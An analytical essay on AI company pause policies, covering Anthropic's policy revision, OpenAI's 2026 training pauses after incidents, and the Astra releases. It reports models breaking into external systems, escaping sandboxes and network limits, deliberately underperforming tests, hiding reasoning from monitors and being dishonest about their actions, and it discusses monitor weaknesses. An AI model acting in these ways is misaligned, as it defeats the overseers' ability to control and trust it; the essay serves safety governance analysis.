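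Anthropic can still choose to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky has written down when he would favour pausing unilaterally. Mowshowitz doubts that this means much. He expects Anthropic to release its models regardless of which mitigations are available, unless doing so is obviously a terrible idea.

### The argument against pausing alone

The researcher who doubted that companies could make strong safety cases in time also thinks that responsible companies wouldn't pause alone, and often shouldn't. A pause long enough to produce such a case might last many years, and the company would no longer be a frontier developer. A company that is notably more careful than its rivals could do more good by using its own powerful models to reduce the danger from theirs.

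Suppose the rivals' models create a 10% chance of catastrophe if the company stops. If it continues, its own models add 2 percentage points, but its safety work removes 3, so the total falls to 9%. If its safety work removes only 1 point, the total rises to 11%. The company can't measure either effect well, and its leaders would much prefer to conclude that continuing lowers the risk.

The researcher expects leaders of less careful companies to reason in the same way, although the companies can't all be more careful than average. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and three companies each believe that they add 2 percentage points and remove 3, but each really removes only 1. All three continue because they think they are helping, and the chance rises to 13%.

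The researcher thinks companies would probably carry on if they believed they were causing a 5% yearly risk of existential catastrophe, but some might stop if their leaders believed the risk was above 50%. If so, a sufficiency limit far below those levels would have little effect on whether a company stops, though it might still affect how much the company spends on safeguards.

### What the pledge was worth

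Mowshowitz thinks that the threat of having to stop made Anthropic invest in safety, and that a list of goals will create less pressure. The classifiers seem to support his view. Supporters of the new policy reply that the old one worked mainly because everyone at the company knew that leadership had publicly adopted the goal and that missing it would be embarrassing. If they are right, Anthropic's new published goals should produce similar results without a threat to pause. The next few years should provide some evidence, though it will be hard to know what Anthropic would have done under the old policy.

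The change also reduced trust in Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who thinks Anthropic should stop scaling up its models. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but it benefited from people believing it was binding. Habryka also considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He and Mowshowitz still want the company held responsible for breaking a promise, even if keeping it would have been worse. Companies now have less reason to believe a competitor that offers to pause if they do.

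GovAI worries that Anthropic has become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting high risk in a report would cause less of a scandal than breaking a pledge. A pause could also have been a credible warning to governments. But GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely, and the old policy made an exception if competitors lacked similar safeguards. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used the exception, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. GovAI prefers that the company openly drop a promise it wouldn't keep.

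Moving away from fixed thresholds could also let danger rise gradually, without any single event that sets off an alarm. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls this a possible "frog-boiling" effect. With a fixed threshold, people at least have to argue about the danger when the threshold is reached.

Dropping the pledge also changes how companies affect one another. If two companies can see each other's safeguards and each matches the other, both can stay at the level where they started, whether strict or lax. GovAI points out that Anthropic has moved from the strict starting point to the lax one for its future safeguards, except when it has a clear lead. But even two companies that start strict may loosen their safeguards in response to a third that ignores safety altogether. Anthropic thinks it is in roughly this situation.

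GovAI concludes that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Karnofsky replies that sufficient regulation looks unlikely, and elsewhere argues that governments find it easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz thinks this second point gives companies a reason to keep their strict commitments, since a government can't copy a practice that every company has dropped.

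### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company first paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and there was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

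The decision therefore followed an accident and a possible breach of a capability threshold, neither of which is an estimate of the remaining risk. OpenAI restarted the large run once new security requirements for its training environments were in place. It had also said that it needed stronger evidence that its models behave as intended, but it didn't say in its August and September announcements what result would have kept the run on hold.

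Anthropic didn't follow with a pause of its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. That may be true, but a company that wanted to avoid losing two weeks would also say so.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

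OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they used. The company said in a statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

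This was closer to a minimum standard than to a comparison with an earlier model, because an easy, hidden route would presumably have kept training on hold. But it is unclear from the statement how difficult the remaining routes are, and a more capable model might find them easy. According to IT之家, OpenAI has also built a control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. On 20 September, this control would have saved time only after somebody had decided to stop the run.

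In a pilot review of some of OpenAI's defences earlier in the year, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the patches.

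These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop alone, but they are much weaker evidence about whether one would stop for years. They lasted two weeks and 11 days, which fits the sceptical researcher's prediction that companies would spend only a small amount of time on safety delays. OpenAI could also tell when it had finished because it had a list of repairs to make, which a company that can't rule out scheming doesn't have.

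### One Astra released, the next withheld

On 1 September, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity. The model scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led tests, it also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

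That is a claim that Astra is safe enough, but most of the evidence in the announcements compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

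Astra therefore let through 8.5% of the hacking requests, about a fifth of Sol's 41%. But Astra is much better at hacking. If attackers made the same number of requests and each request that got through did five times as much harm, the expected harm would be slightly higher than with Sol. In its announcements, OpenAI doesn't estimate how much harm would remain or say how much would have been too much.

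Some comparisons also favoured Sol over Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. This makes both the monitoring and the test results less reliable. Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. The tests differed, so the findings could both be correct, but a company that relies on comparisons has to decide which tests count.

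OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities, reserving advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, but paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get the model within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its claim that the model is safe enough therefore depends heavily on ordinary users being unable to unlock those abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the company's policy for leaving it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice against misuse, even for models at the lower "High" level.

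On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, telling the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest about its actions and at asking permission. It was also less "lazy" about difficult tasks, so OpenAI was weighing persistence against obedience.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Jain also said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The bar may have been a fixed limit, as the phrase suggests, or just the earlier model's score. Outsiders can't tell which, because press accounts give neither the scores nor the pass mark. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report didn't identify the two evaluations either.

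The decision shows that a comparison with an earlier model can stop a release. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by making it, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI hoped to train new models from the same base. If GPT-6.1 had scored slightly better than its predecessor on both tests, a company using only that comparison would have released it, even if both models were too dangerous.

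### A minimum standard and a comparison

A company can combine the two approaches, much as NASA does. It sets a minimum standard that every option must meet, then compares the options that meet it. Not deploying the system is always one of the options, even after release.

Suppose the minimum standard is that even a cautious estimate of the yearly risk of a serious incident must be below 1%. The cautious estimate allows for mistakes in the company's own argument. The company scores the benefit of each option out of 100. (All these numbers are invented.)

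| Option | Best estimate of risk | Cautious estimate | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release with classifiers | 0.8% | 3% | 95 |
| Vetted customers with classifiers | 0.3% | 0.9% | 40 |
| Vetted customers with classifiers and monitoring | 0.2% | 0.6% | 38 |
| Internal use only, without internet access | 0.1% | 0.4% | 10 |
| No use, with the model locked away | Almost 0% | 0.05% | 0 |

If the company counts each 0.1 points of risk as a loss of 3 units of benefit, public release scores 95 − 24 = 71 and would easily win on score alone, but the minimum standard rules it out. Among the remaining options, vetted access scores 32 with monitoring and 31 without it, so the company should add the monitoring even though the standard doesn't require it.

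A company following the British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" would have a stronger duty. With a disproportion factor of 10, it would have to add the monitoring even if doing so reduced the benefit by up to 30 units.

The last two rows are separate because a company that doesn't sell a model may still use it internally. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents inside its own research systems. If internal use breaches the minimum standard, the company has to stop that use too.

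Perhaps nobody can produce a trustworthy risk estimate like 0.6%, so the minimum standard can include conditions that an outsider could check. For example, staff must be able to stop any training run within a minute, the developer must have closed all known routes to the internet, and someone outside the company must have verified that they are closed. Meeting these conditions wouldn't show that the risk is below 1%, but failing one would be a clear reason to stop.

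The company also has to decide in advance what to do when it can show neither that an option is safe enough nor that it is dangerous. Karnofsky's experience suggests that this will be common. The company could reasonably demand more evidence for a release that is wide or hard to reverse. For example, it might accept an incomplete argument for a short trial with vetted users, but not for publishing the model's weights.

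Restricted access also preserves some of the benefit. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, which the company offers only to vetted customers, to find 81 previously unknown, highly severe flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks from selected customers to everyone approved for that tier. Under the combined rule, each extension is a new option that the company would have to check against the minimum standard.

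### When nothing passes and rivals continue

In the hardest case, every way of using the model breaches the standard, and competitors carry on with similar models. The combined rule then requires the company to lock the model away. The argument for an exception is that the company needs to stay at the frontier to do safety research and influence others.

That argument could justify training a model and studying it in a contained environment, but it doesn't obviously justify selling the model to everyone. A company may reply that it needs the revenue to keep up. It should then explain how much revenue it needs and choose the least dangerous release that would provide it.

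When METR first proposed policies of this kind in 2023, it allowed for such an exception, but wanted the company to tell its employees, board and government plainly that its work was no longer safe. Supporters of Anthropic's change now consider that statement too strong, because a company may have no good evidence that the danger is high. The company could still truthfully say, "We cannot show that the risk is below our limit, and we are continuing because our competitors are." A board or regulator could act on this without settling how dangerous the model is.

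A developer can also take a middle course between pausing alone and carrying on. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back new versions of its larger models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. A company with a lead loses little by trying this and can see whether others respond. Mowshowitz advised against a formal announcement because of legal concerns, which suggests that companies may need a government's help to make such restraint reliable.

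The company's leaders are badly placed to decide on an exception alone, since they would be judging how careful they are and would profit from a favourable answer. Mowshowitz wants board members and technical staff, as well as senior managers, to be able to block a model. The sceptical researcher suggests that a company could bind itself to its rule by publishing it and asking employees to hold the company to it. Employees may know more than the board, but many of them own shares and so could also profit from an exception.

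Outside assessors have less to gain than the developer. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI began in November to let Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. Assessors could judge whether a model meets a minimum standard, but they can't resolve the hard case because they can't make a competitor stop.

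A court order against one company has the same limitation. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party approves its guardrails. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies. That reply is convenient for OpenAI, but a halt imposed on one developer does leave the others free to continue.

Only governments can impose a halt on all the developers in their territory, and they would need agreements with one another to cover developers elsewhere. In August, OpenAI voluntarily told the US administration that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). To decide the hard case, a government would need the same information from every developer, including those with no plans to delay. It could then set one risk budget for the whole industry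 and divide it among the companies, which the sceptical researcher compares to a cap-and-trade scheme for pollution.

A government can order rivals to stop at the same time, which removes the main reason for the exception. Its decision could still be as biased as the companies', because it may want its own companies to win the race. Until a government takes on this role, an exception should require the consent of directors with no financial stake in the release and a published opinion from outside assessors. It should also expire after a few months, so that the company has to justify it again using what it has learned since.
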